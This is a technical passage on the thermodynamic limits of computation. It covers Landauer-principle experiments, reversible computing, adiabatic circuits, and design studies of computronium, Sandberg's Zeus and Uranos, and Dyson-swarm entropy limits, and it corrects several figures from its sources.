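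Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon published the first direct test in 2012. Their memory was a silica bead two micrometres across in water. A laser beam switched 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, which created two wells where the bead could rest, with an energy barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. At high laser power the barrier was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT and moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well. Then they stopped the cell and raised the barrier. The procedure was the same whichever well the bead started in.

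The researchers repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times, with pushes lasting from 5 to 40 seconds. Longer pushes produced less heat, and the trend levelled off at 0.72 kT for very slow erasure, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT. Landauer's limit applies only to the average heat, and in some trials the heat was below the limit or even negative because the random motion of the water happened to push the bead the right way.

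This first test had weaknesses. The bead ended in the correct well no more than about 95 per cent of the time, and the heat figures are averages over only the successful trials. The experimenters did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier. That heat should average zero if the barrier changes slowly, but Bérut and colleagues give its simulated value as both 0.7 kT and 10 per cent of the limit, which can't both be right.

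Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved complete erasure in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied the voltage that would push the particle as if it sat in a landscape with two wells. With a barrier of 13 kT between the wells, the particle almost never crossed by accident. To erase the information, the experimenters lowered the barrier, tilted the landscape to one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The work needed, extrapolated to very slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

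They also ran a control experiment without the tilt. The particle then ended in either well at random, so there were two possible states before and two after, and no information was erased overall. The work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Nearly the same manipulation therefore takes very little work when it does not force two states into one, which is better evidence for Landauer's reasoning than the 0.71 alone. Electrical tests gave similar results. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one in which charge crossed a resistor without erasing known information and gave off much less heat than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a 2024 review, gives a figure of 0.01 kT for a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT.

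Other groups have used nanomagnets, which store the bit in their direction of magnetisation, as well as single electrons and trapped ions. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) lists nanomagnets among the devices that release heat on the order of kT per erasure. The memory used in that paper is a tiny conducting lever that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air. A laser tracks the lever's position, and a fast feedback loop adjusts its voltage to create two energy wells. The same laboratory had already come within 1 per cent of Landauer's limit with this kind of device, using erasures that took about a fifth of a second.

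Erasure can release less heat than kT ln 2 if the two wells differ in shape, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). The usual formula applies when the particle has equal room to move in the 0 and 1 wells. A particle that ends in the roomier well loses less entropy.

In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT tested a computer part rather than a bead or lever. They used a DRAM cell, the kind that makes up the main memory of ordinary computers. It stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and a transistor lets the charge in and out. Their cell was sensitive enough for them to count single electrons at 300 K. They watched electrons hop on and off the capacitor over 1,998 erasure cycles and added up the heat from each hop.

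The cell never reached Landauer's limit, even with effectively unlimited time, and the more reliable the erasure, the further it was from the limit. At the setting Shimizu and colleagues describe in most detail, their formula gives about 4.3 kT of heat, six times the minimum. Charge on a capacitor has only one resting level, unlike a bead, which has two wells to rest in. Both stored values lie away from that level, so when the transistor opens, the charge runs back to it and gives off the same total heat however slowly it flows. The researchers think this problem is likely to affect modern electronics broadly, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

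### The extra cost of erasing quickly

Landauer's limit is exact only for an infinitely slow erasure. For a memory like the bead, where friction with the water dominates, the least average work for an erasure lasting a time τ is

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ).

The constant B is roughly the time the particle would take to drift from one well to the other by itself. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) proves upper and lower bounds on the extra heat and confirms that its minimum is inversely proportional to the duration, so halving the time doubles the minimum extra heat.

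B depends strongly on the device. Bérut and colleagues found about 8 seconds for their bead, while the slow erasures of Barros and colleagues imply about 4 milliseconds for the lever. To come within 10 per cent of Landauer's limit, the bead needs two minutes and the lever less than 60 milliseconds. The formula fails for the lever when an erasure takes less than about 2 milliseconds, because heat has no time to escape into the air. Squeezing two wells into one then doubles the lever's temperature and takes at least kT of energy, but as erasures get even shorter, the energy needed rises more slowly than the formula predicts. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find good ways of moving the wells. For an erasure lasting a single vibration, the network's method needed a quarter of the work of the simple method and rarely failed.

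The bead experiment also shows how saving energy can require more matter. Suppose beads like Bérut's erased bits for the reference mind, one bit per operation, while staying within 10 per cent of the minimum heat. Each erasure would take two minutes, so the job would need 1.2 × 10^17 beads, or about a tonne of silica. Erasing ten times faster would need only 100 kilograms of beads but would give off twice the minimum heat.

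### The dispute over Landauer's principle

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for two decades that the usual reasoning behind the principle is wrong. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure, both of which use a single procedure that works whichever state the memory is in. Strong erasure must also leave the surroundings in the same condition whatever the memory held, so that no trace of the old value survives anywhere, while weak erasure may leave a trace.

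His example of weak erasure is a cylinder that holds one gas molecule, with a partition between the left and right halves. If only the molecule's horizontal position counts as the memory, turning the cylinder by 90 degrees erases it, because the molecule ends up at the same horizontal position whichever half it started in. In the idealised case this releases no heat, but the molecule's height still records the old value.

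Norton accepts that strong erasure must create some entropy. A process that creates none can run backwards, but a strong erasure run backwards would take one starting state to two different outcomes by the same procedure, which deterministic laws rule out. This argument doesn't show how much entropy erasure must create. Norton rejects the usual derivation of k ln 2, which assigns entropy to a bit merely because someone doesn't know its value.

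His claim that everyone has neglected a larger source of entropy is more damaging for computer design. At the scale of molecules, random thermal motion can push any process backwards as easily as forwards. A step finishes reliably only if the end state is much more probable than the start, and on the standard account the ratio of the two probabilities determines how much entropy the step creates. For odds of a thousand to one, the step creates k ln 1,000 of entropy, about ten times Landauer's k ln 2. Every step that has to finish creates this entropy, even if it erases nothing.

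James Ladyman and colleagues had published a proof of the principle in 2007, which assumed that a single-molecule gas can expand with almost no dissipation. Norton replied that fluctuations make this impossible. Ladyman and Katie Robertson answered in 2014 that he had not established this, although they admitted that the assumption needed defending. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, then gave a proof that does without it. He treats work and heat as averages over many runs, just as a casino can lose single bets but not its long-run advantage. If one procedure resets two distinguishable states to the same state, with dissipations δ₁ and δ₂, then

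e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1.

The two amounts of dissipation can both be k ln 2, or one can be lower if the other is higher. Cutting one to 0.1k raises the other to at least 2.35k. Myrvold concedes that his bound would be irrelevant if every molecular process dissipated as much as Norton claims, but he argues that fluctuations do not stop a process from coming as close to reversible as one likes.

Much of the disagreement is over what to include in the system. Myrvold lets someone outside the system set the positions of walls and the strengths of fields, and leaves the equipment that does this out of the calculation. Norton treats the memory and everything that acts on it as one system, which must run without anything outside driving it. The laboratory tests can't settle this because they count only the heat from the particle, not from the camera, laser and computer.

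The outcome matters little for a mind that erases bits freely, since the reference mind would still need less than a third of a milliwatt if each operation erased one bit and released a hundred times Landauer's minimum heat. It matters a great deal for a computer that tries to avoid erasure, because the heat Norton describes would be released even if the computer erased nothing.

### How a computer can avoid erasing

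In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its working notes. It first runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally, it runs the program backwards, undoing each step until all the notes are blank again and only the input and the answer are left.

In a reversible computation, each step's input must be recoverable from its output. Adding two numbers is reversible if the machine keeps one of them along with the sum, because subtraction then recovers the other. An AND gate is reversible if it keeps both inputs and writes its result to a separate blank bit.

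Bennett's first scheme roughly doubles the number of steps, and its memory grows with the length of the calculation. His later scheme uses less memory. The machine saves its complete state at a few checkpoints, clears some of them by running backwards, and recomputes them when needed. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) explain in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* that each extra checkpoint doubles the length of calculation the machine can finish without leftover intermediate data, but nearly triples the number of steps.

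A calculation of 1,024 segments, for instance, takes about 2,000 segment-steps if there is room to save every state. With room for only 11 saved states, Bennett's method takes 59,049 segment-steps, about 58 times as many as an ordinary computer.

When memory is short, it can therefore help to erase occasionally. Thumann and Soloveichik give each reversible step a weight of 1 and each erasure a weight of λ, and look for the schedule with the lowest total weight. If λ is below 1, the machine should erase every old checkpoint immediately. As λ rises, the best plan for a long calculation is to work through a block of segments reversibly, erase once and start the next block. With four checkpoints and λ = 8, the best block is four segments long. It takes nine reversible steps and one erasure, for a total weight of 17, or 4.25 per segment. Erasing after every segment would give a weight of 9 per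 segment. With eight checkpoints, the best block is 7 segments long at λ = 5 and 22 at λ = 50.

### Errors and news from outside

Even a perfectly reversible design has to erase some bits, because correcting an error turns many possible wrong states into one right state, which is logically irreversible. Sandberg points out that errors become rare if each bit sits in a deep energy well, since the chance that thermal noise knocks it out is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the depth. A deeper well takes no extra energy per operation as long as no errors occur. With E at 10^-19 joules, typical of a chemical bond, the factor at 300 K is about 3 × 10^-11. If each of the reference mind's operations had that chance of an error, there would be about 30,000 errors a second, and erasing one bit for each would take about 10^-16 watts.

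A machine can undo its own calculations by retracing their steps, but it can't undo events in the outside world, such as a conversation or a change in the weather. A mind that takes in unpredictable information must therefore either erase it at some point or keep it for good. Suppose it takes in 10 million bits a second. Erasing them at that rate takes very little power, with a minimum of 3 × 10^-14 watts. Keeping them adds 3 × 10^14 bits a year, enough to fill a memory of 10^16 bits in about 30 years, and after that the mind would need more and more matter to store new information.

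### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

An adiabatic circuit moves electric charge gradually and recovers most of the energy afterwards. Candidate technologies for building one include adapted versions of CMOS (the standard technology for silicon chips) and superconducting circuits. Recent work on reversible CMOS includes tools and design studies whose results are projections. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a program that converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one in any of eight adiabatic styles, choosing the option that uses the least energy at each stage. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes how to replace the gates of an existing CMOS chip with reversible ones, and predicts that the chip's area would increase.

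*RENESIS* also explains why these circuits lose much more than Landauer's minimum when they do erase a bit. A bit's energy is stored in its charge, and the circuit can return that charge to the power supply only along a path that depends on the bit's value. If the circuit no longer has the information needed to undo the bit, it has no such path, and all the switching energy becomes heat. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies of 2014 at around 1,000 kT, over a thousand times Landauer's limit. For these circuits, the practical reason to avoid erasure is to save the switching energy, but doing so adds wires, leftover outputs and the steps needed to undo those outputs.

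### Saving joules costs kilogram-years

The energy lost in an adiabatic circuit depends on how fast it works. Suppose a circuit charges a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R, at a steady rate over a time t. The current is CV/t. A current I heats a resistance at a rate of I²R, so the total heat over the time t is

E = (CV/t)² × R × t = RC²V²/t.

Charging a circuit's capacitance gradually, over ten times as long, cuts the heat to a tenth. An ordinary chip connects the capacitance to the full voltage at once and loses ½CV² as heat, however long it then waits. *RENESIS* describes the trade of speed for energy as "roughly one for one". Jun and colleagues measured the same pattern in their particle experiment. The work for a cycle that erased nothing was inversely proportional to the cycle's duration.

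The slower circuit also occupies its hardware for longer. If a device has mass m and each operation takes a time t, one operation uses m × t of hardware-time, measured in kilogram-seconds or kilogram-years. With A standing for RC²V²,

energy per operation × hardware-time per operation = (A/t) × (m × t) = A × m.

The time cancels. For a given device the product is fixed, so any saving in energy requires the same proportional increase in hardware-time.

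Suppose a reversible machine weighs one kilogram and runs a reference mind at full speed on 100 watts. If every circuit is slowed tenfold, keeping the mind at its old speed takes ten such machines. With only one machine, the mind runs ten times more slowly.

| Arrangement | Mass | Power | Calendar time per subjective year | Hardware-time per subjective year | Energy per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
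| One machine, full speed | 1 kg | 100 W | 1 year | 1 kg-year | 880 kWh |
| Ten machines, one-tenth speed | 10 kg | 10 W | 1 year | 10 kg-years | 88 kWh |
| One machine, one-tenth speed | 1 kg | 1 W | 10 years | 10 kg-years | 88 kWh |

The last row looks like a hundredfold saving because the power falls to one watt, but the machine also does a tenth of the work. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, has an example of the same kind, in which slowing a machine to 3 per cent of its speed reduces its heat output a thousandfold. The energy per operation falls only about 32-fold, and it would take about 32 times as much hardware to restore the original rate. (Less heat per kilogram also makes a large machine easier to cool.)

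Using ten machines works only if the mind's computation can be split between them, in which case it needs more processors but no more memory. If each step depends on the one before, extra hardware can't make up for slower circuits, and the mind has to slow down. Its memory and processors are then occupied for ten times as long per subjective year.

The trade of hardware-time for energy savings gets worse as circuits get slower. Transistors constantly leak a little current, so beyond some point a longer operation loses more energy through leakage than it saves. The remaining erasures also set a minimum energy use that slower operation cannot reduce. As reversible steps use less energy relative to erasures, λ rises, and the schedule that uses the least energy erases less often and repeats more steps, which takes still more hardware-time.

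Making the extra hardware also takes energy. Suppose manufacturing takes 44 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and a machine lasts five years, which adds about 8.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram-year. The full-speed machine then uses a total of about 885 kilowatt-hours per subjective year. Slowing down tenfold reduces this to 175, half for running the machines and half for making them. Slowing down a hundredfold brings the total back to about 885, nearly all of it for manufacturing, and the mind then uses 100 kilogram-years of hardware per subjective year.

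## Design studies of matter arranged for computing

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. Quantum theory limits how fast a kilogram of matter could compute, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing information, but neither describes a machine. In a design study, researchers choose a material and a layout for one, then work out how many bits it could store, how fast it could switch and how it would get rid of its heat.

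### From programmable matter to computronium

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed "programmable matter", a material made of huge numbers of identical processors that each exchange data only with their neighbours. (Margolus later proved the speed limit that carries his name and Levitin's.) Such a material could simulate almost any real object, because the parts of real objects also act mainly on their neighbours. In his curriculum vitae, Toffoli (2021) describes CAM-8, a computer he and Margolus developed between 1987 and 1993, as an embodiment of the idea. He calls its design "indefinitely scalable", meaning that a builder can keep adding cells without changing the design.

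In 1998 Margolus predicted that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be large crystals of identical elements, because identical elements are easier to design, build and test. He also expected the elements to be invertible, so they could run backwards and avoid erasing information.

The word "computronium" no longer refers to any one design. Some writers mean a perfect arrangement of atoms that people may never achieve, and others mean the best arrangement that existing materials allow. Neither definition gives a figure for operations per kilogram, which has to come from a specific design.

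In 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson offered "crude and clumsy methods" of building enormous structures in space as an existence proof, as Wright (2023) recounts in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. If a crude method breaks no law of physics, the structure is possible in principle, and a better method would only strengthen that conclusion. Designs for computing matter can serve the same purpose, but their consistency with known physics doesn't show that anyone could manufacture the machines, repair them or write software for them. For comparison with the structures Dyson described, Wright puts the total area of solar panels in Earth orbit at very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre.

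### Drexler's mechanical computer

The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out one of the most detailed designs in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. His computer is mechanical and uses rods a few atoms thick with knobs on them. A rod can slide only if no knob on a crossing rod blocks it, so one rod controls another much as a transistor controls a current. Signals travel through the rods at the speed of sound, about 17 kilometres per second in diamond, but the rods are so short that a switch takes about a nanosecond.

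Drexler's processor fits about a million of these switches into a cube 400 nanometres wide. It performs a billion instructions per second and draws about 60 nanowatts. A trillion such processors would together perform 10^21 instructions per second and fill about 6 per cent of a cubic centimetre, leaving room for memory and cooling. At Drexler's rounded efficiency of 10^16 instructions per joule, the whole cubic centimetre would draw 100,000 watts. Nick Bostrom cites this machine in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) as a system the size of a sugar cube, "excluding cooling and power supply".

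An instruction, such as adding two numbers, takes many elementary steps, so it is more like an operation in the brain estimates than a bit flip. If one instruction did the work of one operation, the reference mind would need a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of this material and a tenth of a watt. Present AI hardware needs 10,000 times as much power. Each instruction in Drexler's design still releases about 35,000 times the minimum heat for erasing one bit at room temperature, so the design is far from the thermodynamic limit.

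Leaving out the cooling greatly understates the machine's size. A litre of water absorbs 4,200 joules for each degree it warms, so removing 100,000 watts with water that warms by 20 degrees takes 1.2 litres per second. Even if the water filled the sugar cube's entire cross-section, it would have to flow at 12 metres per second. In space, where a machine can shed heat only by radiating it, the cube would need about 220 square metres of radiator at 300 K.

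At the density of diamond, the cube weighs 3.5 grams, which gives 3 × 10^23 instructions per second per kilogram. If the pumps and radiator weighed 100 kilograms, including them would lower the figure to 10^19, a reduction by a factor of nearly 30,000.

### How tightly matter can hold bits

A memory that only stores information needs very little cooling, so its density is easier to estimate. Sandberg compares several ways of storing a bit in molecules. Pure DNA uses 32 atoms per bit, and one proposed molecular switch uses 29. Drexler suggested a long carbon chain with either a hydrogen or a fluorine atom at each marked position, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. He estimated about ten atoms per bit, allowing for packing and the devices that read the chain.

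Sandberg converts ten atoms per bit to about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre at the density of diamond. This is low by a factor of three or four, because diamond has 1.8 × 10^23 atoms per cubic centimetre, which would give nearly 2 × 10^22 bits. At his figure, a mind that has to store 10^16 bits would need a cube of memory 0.13 millimetres wide, weighing about seven millionths of a gram.

Denser matter would save far more space than mass. In a white dwarf, the collapsed core of a dead star, a cubic centimetre can weigh a tonne. Sandberg suggests storing up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre there, as a pattern of carbon-12 and carbon-13 nuclei. That is 20 million times his figure for molecules per cubic centimetre, but only about 70 times as many bits per gram. The matter stays that dense only under the gravity of a star, and Sandberg doubts whether it could also process information.

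High speed is harder to achieve in a small volume than dense memory. Sandberg considers a cubic centimetre of material that holds 10^12 bits, a tiny fraction of what it could store, and erases each bit 10^15 times a second, about the fastest rate that chemical bonds allow. At room temperature, the erasures would release at least 2.8 million watts of heat, enough to vaporise the material. A computer filled with memory therefore can't run all its parts at full speed unless it erases very few bits.

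### Bradbury's planet-sized estimate

Bostrom also cites a rough estimate by Robert Bradbury of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. At Drexler's efficiency of 10^16 operations per joule, such a computer would use 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output. To radiate that much power, a solid ball the size of Jupiter would need a surface temperature of about 13,000 K, more than twice the Sun's.

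The estimate makes sense only if the planet's worth of matter is spread over a much larger area. Bradbury favoured such a design, the "Matrioshka brain", which he named after the nested Russian dolls. It surrounds a star with several shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called solid planet-sized computers obsolete because they could not use a star's full power without melting and would waste most of their energy pumping coolant.

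A machine with Jupiter's mass that performs 10^42 operations per second averages 5 × 10^14 per kilogram. Drexler's bare sugar cube performs about 600 million times as many per kilogram. Both figures describe the same kind of processor, so scaling up the small sample's performance to the mass of a planet would overestimate the larger machine's performance by that factor.

### The largest sphere that can cool itself

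Suppose a solid sphere of radius R produces P watts of heat in every cubic metre. It produces (4/3)πR³P watts in total. Its surface, at temperature T, can radiate 4πR²σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K⁴. The largest sphere that can keep its temperature steady is the one for which these are equal, and so

R = 3σT⁴/P.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later essay by Sandberg, applies the formula at 3,600 K, above which he expects any molecular material to melt. Computer chips at the time gave off somewhat less than 100 watts per square centimetre. Sandberg assumes a machine that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre, which limits the sphere to a radius of 29 centimetres. At the human brain's power density, about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, the limit is two kilometres.

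These results assume that heat reaches the surface easily and that the computer works while white-hot. Silicon chips could not, since silicon melts at about 1,700 K. The largest possible radius depends on the fourth power of the temperature, so running at 360 K instead of 3,600 K makes it 10,000 times smaller. A ball of computing material at 100 watts per cubic centimetre could then be at most 0.03 millimetres in radius, and a ball of the brain-like material at most 20 centimetres. At body temperature, the formula gives 11 centimetres for brain tissue, a little larger than a real brain, which blood also cools.

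The formula can also be rearranged to give the most heat that a passively cooled sphere can produce per cubic metre, P = 3σT⁴/R, which falls as the sphere grows. A sphere with ten times the radius has 1,000 times the mass but only 100 times the surface. If each operation releases a fixed amount of heat, the larger sphere can perform 100 times as many operations per second, which is a tenth as many per kilogram. At the size of a planet, even a sphere at 3,600 K can produce only about five watts of heat per cubic metre.

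Cutting the same matter into small pieces and spacing them out avoids the loss. Each piece has its own surface and can run at the full rate for its size, as long as its neighbours do not block too much of its view of empty space. The machine needs no more mass, but it takes up far more room, and signals take longer to cross it.

### Coolant takes over the volume

A builder who wants a compact machine can pump the heat out through pipes, but these take up space that processors could use. Sandberg's essay works out how much. Let V(R) be the volume of computing material inside radius R, and let X be the heat that one square metre of pipe cross-section can carry. All the heat from inside radius R, which is PV watts, has to pass through the next layer, so the pipes take up PV/X square metres of that layer's area. The rest is free for computing material:

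dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

Processors can fill almost all of the space near the centre. Further out, pipes from the interior leave less room for them. For a large sphere, the share of the volume that computes approaches 3X/(PR), so doubling the radius halves the share.

Sandberg applied this to a sphere one kilometre in radius. He assumed quantum-dot circuits, which represent bits by the positions of single electrons, that produce 61,787 watts of heat per cubic metre, and pipes that carry away 100,000 watts per square metre. He gave the computing volume as 7.7 million cubic metres, but his formula gives about 20 million, which is still only 0.5 per cent of the sphere.

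His value for X may be too pessimistic. He took it from the rate at which heat passes from a surface into a moving fluid, but the pipes' cross-section depends on how much heat the fluid can carry away. Water flowing at one metre per second and warming by one degree carries 4.2 million watts per square metre. With that value, processors could fill about 18 per cent of the sphere, or less if the pipes bringing in cool water are included. For much larger spheres, the computing share still halves with each doubling of the radius.

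Slowing reversible circuits down can increase the sphere's total computing speed. At a thirty-second of full speed, the circuits give off only a thousandth of the heat, so with Sandberg's original pipes they could fill 86 per cent of the sphere. The sphere would then hold 178 times as much computing material and perform between five and six times as many operations per second.

Whether slowing down uses matter better depends on which matter is counted. Each kilogram of computing material does a thirty-second of the work it did before. But if the coolant and pipes are about as dense as the processors, each kilogram of the whole sphere does more than five times as much work as before.

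The pipes only bring the heat to the surface. At full speed, the sphere of one-kilometre radius with Sandberg's pipes produces 1.25 × 10^12 watts. Radiating this at 300 K would take about 2,700 square kilometres of radiator, slightly more than the area of Luxembourg.

### Zeus: a cold diamond sphere

In his 1999 paper, Sandberg sketched very large computers to see which limits mattered most. One of them, Zeus, is a ball of nearly solid diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and a mass of 10^25 kg, 1.8 times that of the Earth. Its builders would have to collect the carbon from the cores of giant planets or from a star. Sandberg calculates that gravity would crush the bonds of a diamond sphere with a radius above about 9,760 kilometres, so Zeus is close to the maximum size.

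Zeus is heavier than the Earth and runs at 4 K, just above the temperature of space. At that temperature, its surface can release only about 10^10 watts, comparable to the output of ten large nuclear power stations. If each erasure releases the minimum possible heat, Zeus can erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second. At 300 K, the same sphere could erase about 600,000 times as many bits per second but would take 46 million times as much power.

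The processing units, or nodes, are cubes 0.3 millimetres wide. Light travels that distance in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), which is also the time one switching operation takes. Each node links to about 100 others. Nearly all of these links are short, but 1 per cent run to distant parts of the sphere, so a message can get from any node to any other in a few hops.

Those few long links fill nearly all of Zeus. There is one long link for every two nodes. On average it is 12,000 kilometres long and a tenth of a micrometre wide, which gives it a volume of 1.2 × 10^-7 cubic metres. Each node's half of that is about 2,200 times the volume of the node itself, which is 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres. Sandberg puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface, where they are easiest to cool, and fills the interior with optical links.

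The number of long links grows with the number of nodes and their length grows with the radius, so the ratio of wiring volume to processor volume is proportional to the radius. In a sphere with a radius of four kilometres, the two volumes would be equal. A crystal of the kind Margolus described, with links only between neighbours, would avoid this growth in wiring, but a message crossing a crystal the size of Zeus would pass through some 60 billion cells.

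Wiring can take up a lot of space without weighing much. Sandberg allows the links to be either glass-like fibres or beams of light through a vacuum. The node layer weighs about 5 × 10^21 kg, or 0.05 per cent of Zeus's mass. A machine that used beams and a lightweight frame to hold everything in place might keep most of Zeus's volume with far less matter, although Sandberg did not design such a frame.

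His node count for Zeus is about a billion times too high. He gives 5 × 10^37 nodes, but dividing the volume of the layer by the volume of a node gives about 5 × 10^28. At one operation per picosecond per node, Zeus would perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second, not the 10^49 he reports. He also says the true rate might be up to a trillion times higher, because each node could contain many processors working in parallel.

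Heat makes even the corrected rate hard to reach. Zeus could perform only one erasure for every 190 million operations, so nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible. If John Norton is right that every step that has to finish creates entropy, and each step needs odds of a thousand to one in favor of finishing, then 10^10 watts at 4 K would allow about 2.6 × 10^31 steps per second, cutting the machine's speed by a factor of about two billion.

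Communication also produces heat. With the corrected number of nodes, Zeus has 2.5 × 10^30 links. If each bit sent turned an energy of kT into heat, sending about 70 bits per second over every link would use the entire heat budget and leave none for computing. Sandberg expects a careful design to recover most of the energy in its signals. Thermal errors are a smaller concern, because at 4 K random motion almost never knocks a bit out of an energy well as deep as a chemical bond. Cosmic rays would cause most of the remaining errors, so Zeus has a shield.

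A signal takes 0.06 seconds, or 60 billion switching times, to cross Zeus. A single mind might still occupy all of it. Sandberg notes that a human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second, so a mind running at human speed could extend over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. A mind a thousand times faster would have to fit within 30 kilometres.

### Uranos: a swarm around a star

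Uranos, Sandberg's contrasting design, is a vast number of separate structures orbiting a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It uses all the matter in the solar system outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium, a total he puts at 1.7 × 10^26 kg. About 1 per cent of this mass is used to collect energy, and the rest can store and process information.

A swarm is the natural form because a rigid shell would buckle, while separate objects in orbit don't need to support one another. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), an earlier paper by Wright, calculates that a shell ten metres thick and as dense as water would need to be about a billion times as stiff as the strongest known material to withstand the Sun's gravity. The required stiffness is the same at any radius, so moving the shell further out does not help.

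Uranos operates at 395 K on 3 × 10^25 watts, enough for 7.9 × 10^45 bit erasures per second. That power is about 8 per cent of the 4 × 10^26 watts Sandberg gives for the Sun, although he says it assumes 30 per cent efficiency. At 30 per cent, Uranos could erase about 3 × 10^46 bits per second. Uranos has 17 times the mass of Zeus and, by Sandberg's figures, can erase 3 × 10^13 times as many bits, although he gives this ratio as 10^22.

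His node count for Uranos is also too high. He gives 10^39 nodes of the same type as in Zeus, but at the density of diamond each node weighs about a ten-thousandth of a gram, so the available matter would make only about 2 × 10^33 nodes.

| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10^25 kg | 1.7 × 10^26 kg |
| Form | Ball 9,000 km in radius | Swarm 150 million km from its star |
| Temperature | 4 K | 395 K |
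| Power | 10^10 W | 3 × 10^25 W |
| Bit erasures per second | 2.6 × 10^32 | 7.9 × 10^45 |
| Operations per second, as Sandberg gives them | 10^49 | 10^51 |
| Operations per second, from his node size | 5 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^45 |

With the corrected count, Uranos would have enough energy to erase about four bits per operation, so it relies much less on reversible computing than Zeus does. Energy would still limit full arithmetic. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the supply could support at most 8 × 10^42 operations per second. At Drexler's efficiency, it could support at most 3 × 10^41, less than a thousandth of what the nodes could otherwise do.

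Uranos has better cooling but longer delays, since a signal between two distant parts takes 11 minutes on average. A mind whose parts must all respond to one another within a fraction of a second would have to stay inside a small region of the swarm. Sandberg suggests combining the two designs, with cold bodies like Zeus orbiting outside a hot swarm and storing the information it processes.

### The limit on computing with starlight

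Sandberg estimated how much of a star's energy a swarm could use and divided it by the heat per erasure. Wright derived the limit directly from entropy. A swarm around a star cannot store energy for long, so it must radiate all the energy it receives. If the star's output is L and its surface temperature is T*, the arriving light carries entropy at a rate of 4L/3T*. (The 4/3 appears because light exerts pressure.) The same energy leaves the swarm at a lower temperature T and carries away 4L/3T. The difference is the entropy that the computers can add, and each erased bit adds k ln 2. The number of erasures per second is therefore at most

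r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*).

To reach this limit, the swarm must avoid sending heat back towards the star. Wright relies on optical circulators, devices that let light in through one opening and send returning light out through another. He treats them as an existence proof, in Dyson's sense, that a swarm could do this.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second, 16 times Sandberg's figure for Uranos. The two calculations use almost the same temperatures, so nearly all the difference comes from how much sunlight each includes. With an ordinary heat engine running at maximum power, Wright's figure would be about a fifth lower.

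Wright's analysis also reverses how efficiency depends on size. Sandberg treated the shell as the hot end of an engine and space as the cold end, which makes a small, hot shell more efficient. In Wright's analysis, the star is the hot end and the shell's surface is the cold end, so efficiency rises as the shell gets larger and cooler. Sandberg calculated that the best shell would have a radius of 629 light-hours and could erase 1.2 × 10^50 bits per second, though he thought it far too large to build. By Wright's formula, a shell of that size could erase at most about 9 × 10^48 bits per second.

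Larger shells, however, use matter less efficiently. Once a shell catches all the star's light, its temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its radius, so the number of erasures rises in proportion to that square root. If the mass grows with the shell's area, the number of erasures grows only as the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the erasures therefore takes 16 times the mass, and each kilogram performs an eighth as many.

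A builder with little matter would get more computing from each kilogram by putting it close to the star, where more light falls on each square metre. Taken literally, the formula puts the best position for a small computer at 1.8 times the star's radius, where the machine would reach 4,300 K and melt. A material that can work at 1,000 K could orbit at about 0.15 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Each square metre would then erase about 15 times as many bits as it would at the Earth's distance, even though each erasure takes more energy.

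The parts of a swarm also shade one another. If their orbits are random and their total area equals that of a complete sphere, they catch only 63 per cent of the light. Wright finds that the best swarm for computing orbits at about 70 per cent of the radius of a complete shell with the same area. It has about twice the area needed to surround the star at that distance and catches about 86 per cent of the light.

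By the same formula, Bradbury's nested shells compute no more than a single shell. Suppose an inner shell at temperature T₁ passes its heat to an outer one at T₂. The inner shell's share of the computation is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer shell's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which is what the outer shell could do alone. If the engines fall short of the ideal, inner shells reduce the total.

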